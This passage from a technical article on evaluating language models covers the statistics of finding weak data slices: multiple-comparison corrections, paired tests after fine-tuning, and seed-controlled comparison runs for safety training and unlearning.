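A rough calculation shows that the 93% may mean little. Three properties that each apply to half of the examples would together pick out about 14 of the 115. With an overall error rate of 51%, a random group of 14 has at least 13 errors about once in 800 tries. But there are nearly 48,000 ways to specify three out of 34 yes-or-no properties, so about 60 such groups would appear by chance. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which introduced an earlier search tool, Slice Finder, warned that some slices would look bad by chance in a large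 search.

One of the three properties looked promising on its own. In the discovery set of a separate LongBench analysis, documents with many name-like phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the other documents. Testing that property alone gave a p-value of 0.008, where the p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real association. Correcting for all 34 candidates raised it to 0.28. On the holdout set, the difference shrank to 5 points.

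These results show that SliceLine's error rates are not enough reason to believe its groups are real, but they don't prove that the groups arose by chance. JANUS tested mostly single properties on these benchmarks, not SliceLine's combinations, so nobody has checked the 93% group on new examples.

### False reports and missed patterns

JANUS doesn't do better than older methods. On the controlled questions, Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% limit selected the same six descriptors, and like JANUS it selected none on the public benchmarks. That procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *r* for which

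*p* at rank *r* ≤ *q* × *r* / *L*,

where *q* is the limit, here 0.10. It then accepts everything up to that rank. With 6 of 10 descriptors accepted, the cutoff was 0.06, so this correction was looser than a plain 5% test, which accepted only four. When much of a list is real, Benjamini–Hochberg can afford to include weaker findings. With a 5% limit it accepted only two.

To measure false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors among the examples, which removed every real pattern, and repeated the audit 50,000 times. They also simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property truly raised the error rate. The last column of this table gives the results for a rise of 10 points:

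| Audit | Any false report, Benjamini–Hochberg | Any false report, JANUS | Real 10-point pattern confirmed, JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 1.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 1.6% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 1.4% | 8.5% | 1.5% |

With so few examples, JANUS is about as likely to report a pattern when none exists as to confirm a real 10-point difference. On LongBench, it is much more likely to confirm a real difference of that size. The comparison is approximate because the last column comes from a simplified simulation, but a single moderate pattern from an audit with so few examples would deserve little trust.

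The number of decoys explains much of the difference between the audits. LongBench had 41 descriptors and 100 decoys. Under the formula, a lone descriptor can pass only if no decoy reaches its lift. If all 141 lifts are due to chance, the largest belongs to a real descriptor about 29% of the time (41/141). The measured rate at the discovery stage was 23%. In a repeat of the experiment, increasing the decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut the rate of false confirmed reports from 8.4% to 3.7%. Shuffling labels takes little compute, so there is little reason to use only 100 decoys.

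The holdout check helped both methods, but it can still pass properties that have no effect. In a holdout set of 60 examples, a property with no effect that applies to half of them will show a difference of at least 10 points in the required direction more than one time in five. The check can also reject properties with small real effects. A property that raises the error rate by 10 points will fall short of a 10-point minimum about half the time, however many examples there are. A developer who cares about 8-point losses has to set a lower minimum before looking at the results.

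JANUS needed a difference of about 36 points in the two smaller searches, and 46 in the LongBench search, to confirm a single real pattern in 80% of simulations. It could find the long-chain problem because the difference there was 57.5 points. The empty results on the public benchmarks are therefore very weak evidence against moderate weaknesses.

### The same check after a fine-tune

A comparison of two model versions has an advantage over these audits because each question acts as its own control. Suppose a slice has 100 questions. After the fine-tune, 15 answers broke and 5 healed, so the mean of *d*, the change in score, is −0.10. The variance of *d* is

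0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10² = 0.19,

and the standard error of the mean is √(0.19/100), or about 4.4 points. If accuracy fell from 80% to 70% and someone treated the two scores as independent, they would get a standard error of 6.1 points and might miss a real loss.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of McNemar's 1947 test, which uses only the answers that changed. If the fine-tune made the model neither better nor worse on the slice, each of the 20 changed answers was equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The probability that at least 15 of them would go from right to wrong is then 2.1%.

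That would be fairly good evidence if someone had chosen this slice before the test. If it was the worst of 50 candidates, Bonferroni would require a p-value below 0.001, which this slice clearly doesn't meet. With Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, it would pass only if at least ten other slices had p-values as small, which might happen after a fine-tune that did widespread damage.

The number of questions needed to detect such a loss is roughly

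*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (share of answers that change) / (loss)².

For a p-value below 0.001, *z*₁ is 3.09, and for an 80% chance of detecting the loss, *z*₂ is 0.84. With 20% of answers changing and a 10-point loss, *n* is about 310. The coin-toss test needs slightly more, about 320, because it works with whole numbers of answers. If the slice makes up 2% of a test, the complete test would need 16,000 questions. Larger losses can be detected with far fewer questions. If 35% of answers broke and 5% healed, about 70 questions in the slice would be enough.

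A holdout set reduces the number of questions needed because fewer candidate slices have to be tested. A developer could search one set of questions, choose the five worst slices, and write new questions only for those. Each slice would then need a p-value below 0.01, which takes about 200 questions for the same 10-point loss. The total is 1,000 questions instead of 16,000, plus those used in the search.

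Kübler and colleagues also suggest saving work by removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran a Llama model ten times on about 12,000 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and found that it got 5,604 of them always right or always wrong. Removing such questions kept 86% of the changes caused by one compression method. This makes sense for compression but would be risky for unlearning, because lost knowledge should show up in questions the original model always answers correctly. A developer should therefore remove only the questions the original model always gets wrong.

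They also offer a "max drop" test for groups with existing labels, such as the subjects in MMLU. It finds the task with the most statistically significant loss, then simulates coin tosses for every task to see how often the worst one would look that bad by luck. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, and a test on all the answers together found no significant change (p = 0.21). The max drop test gave p = 0.014. This may be a real loss on one task that doesn't show in the average, but the study made 17 such comparisons, so one result like this wouldn't be surprising by chance alone.

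Singh stresses in the audit of compressed models that finding no significant loss doesn't show that a slice is safe. Showing safety requires a separate test with its own margin. To show that a slice has lost no more than 5 points when 20% of its answers change, a developer would need about 500 questions, even if the true loss is zero.

### Correcting for the search

Simply counting the candidates works only if they exist before anyone looks at the errors. Methods such as Domino use the errors to form the groups, so a method that returns five slices may in effect have considered thousands. JANUS therefore requires that any errors used to propose descriptors come from a third set of examples, separate from the discovery and holdout sets.

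A developer could also shuffle the change scores among the questions, rerun the entire search, and record the loss in the worst slice, repeating this a few hundred times. If the worst slice in the real data has a larger loss than 95% of the worst slices in the shuffled data, it is probably not due to chance. This test requires more clustering but no new answers from either model.

Changes from a fine-tune have to be shuffled only among questions with about the same original score, because easy questions tend to show a loss after almost any update. *SubROC* (2025), a search method for classifiers, handles a similar problem by comparing each subgroup with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance.

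### Why a comparison run is needed

These tests can show that a slice got worse, but not that the safety training caused the decline. Any further training changes some answers, and the result depends partly on the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the seed matters. They fine-tuned two small open models on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, with five seeds for each combination, and gave every version 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another, a difference of about 40 requests with the same data and settings. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different results, because its answers were partly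 random.

The study measured responses to harmful requests, so it doesn't show how much answers to harmless questions vary. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) provide closer evidence in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*. They trained RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, on yes-or-no reading questions. Its accuracy varied by less than half a point across five seeds, but two versions disagreed on 5.2% of the answers on average. A developer who compared any two versions could find "damaged" slices, even though neither had received safety training.

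Average unlearning scores can also look steady even when scores on some slices vary. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports little variation over three seeds in its scores for forgetting and retained knowledge. In the knowledge-hole study, however, scores on questions close to the forget set varied widely between runs of one recipe. Many studies can't measure this variation because they use one seed, which *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) lists as a limitation.

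Two kinds of comparison run answer different questions. Repeating the safety training with another seed shows whether the recipe reliably damages the slice. Training the original model on a similar amount of harmless data shows how much of the damage would have followed from any fine-tuning. Suppose the slice of 100 questions lost 10 points after safety training and 7 after harmless training. Only 3 points would then be specific to the safety data. The original model's score cancels out of this calculation:

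(safety − original) − (harmless − original) = safety − harmless.

The developer can therefore compare the two fine-tuned models directly, using the same paired test as before. This also removes most of the problem with easy questions, since both were fine-tuned from the same model.

But harmless data isn't completely neutral. In all of Fraser and colleagues' experiments on the open models, ordinary fine-tuning made the models comply with more unsafe requests. It could also make a model refuse fewer harmless questions than the original, which would make the safety-trained model look worse by comparison. When Fraser and colleagues instead trained a Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, its compliance with unsafe requests rose far less. Training on the model's own answers is a gentler comparison because it repeats the training process with almost no new content. The developer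 should report how much each model changed from the original, as well as the difference between the two models.

The grading needs a comparison too, because a judge model's scores may reflect a fine-tuned model's new style rather than the quality of its answers. For fine-tunes on ordinary data, *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends scoring harmless prompts with the same judge used for harmful ones, to reveal any change in how the judge scores answers. After safety training, grading the harmless run in the same way serves a similar purpose.

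One run of each kind may not be enough, because extra questions don't reduce the variation between seeds. If a slice's score has a standard deviation of *s* between seeds, and there are *m* runs of each kind, the standard error from the seeds alone is

*s* × √(2/*m*).

If *s* is 4 points, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points with one run of each kind and 2.5 points with five of each. With only a single pair of runs, it would be hard to attribute a 10-point loss to the safety data, even with a million questions.

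The starting model adds another source of variation. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers with 75 different seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. The seed of the original training often mattered more than the seed of the unlearning. With *I* starting models and *J* unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

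(variance between starting models + variance between unlearning runs / *J*) / *I*.

Increasing *J* does not reduce the first term, so ten runs from one starting model can give a precise but unrepresentative answer. This is a problem when claiming that an unlearning method generally damages some subject. A developer who only wants to know how the method affects one particular model can keep that model fixed and vary the unlearning seed.

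A slice that fails on fresh questions needs attention even if other seeds wouldn't have damaged it, because the loss affects users of the released model whatever its cause. The developer can use the comparison runs to choose a repair. If only one seed in five damages the slice, the developer can release a different run. If every safety run damages it and the harmless runs don't, the safety data or the training method has to change.
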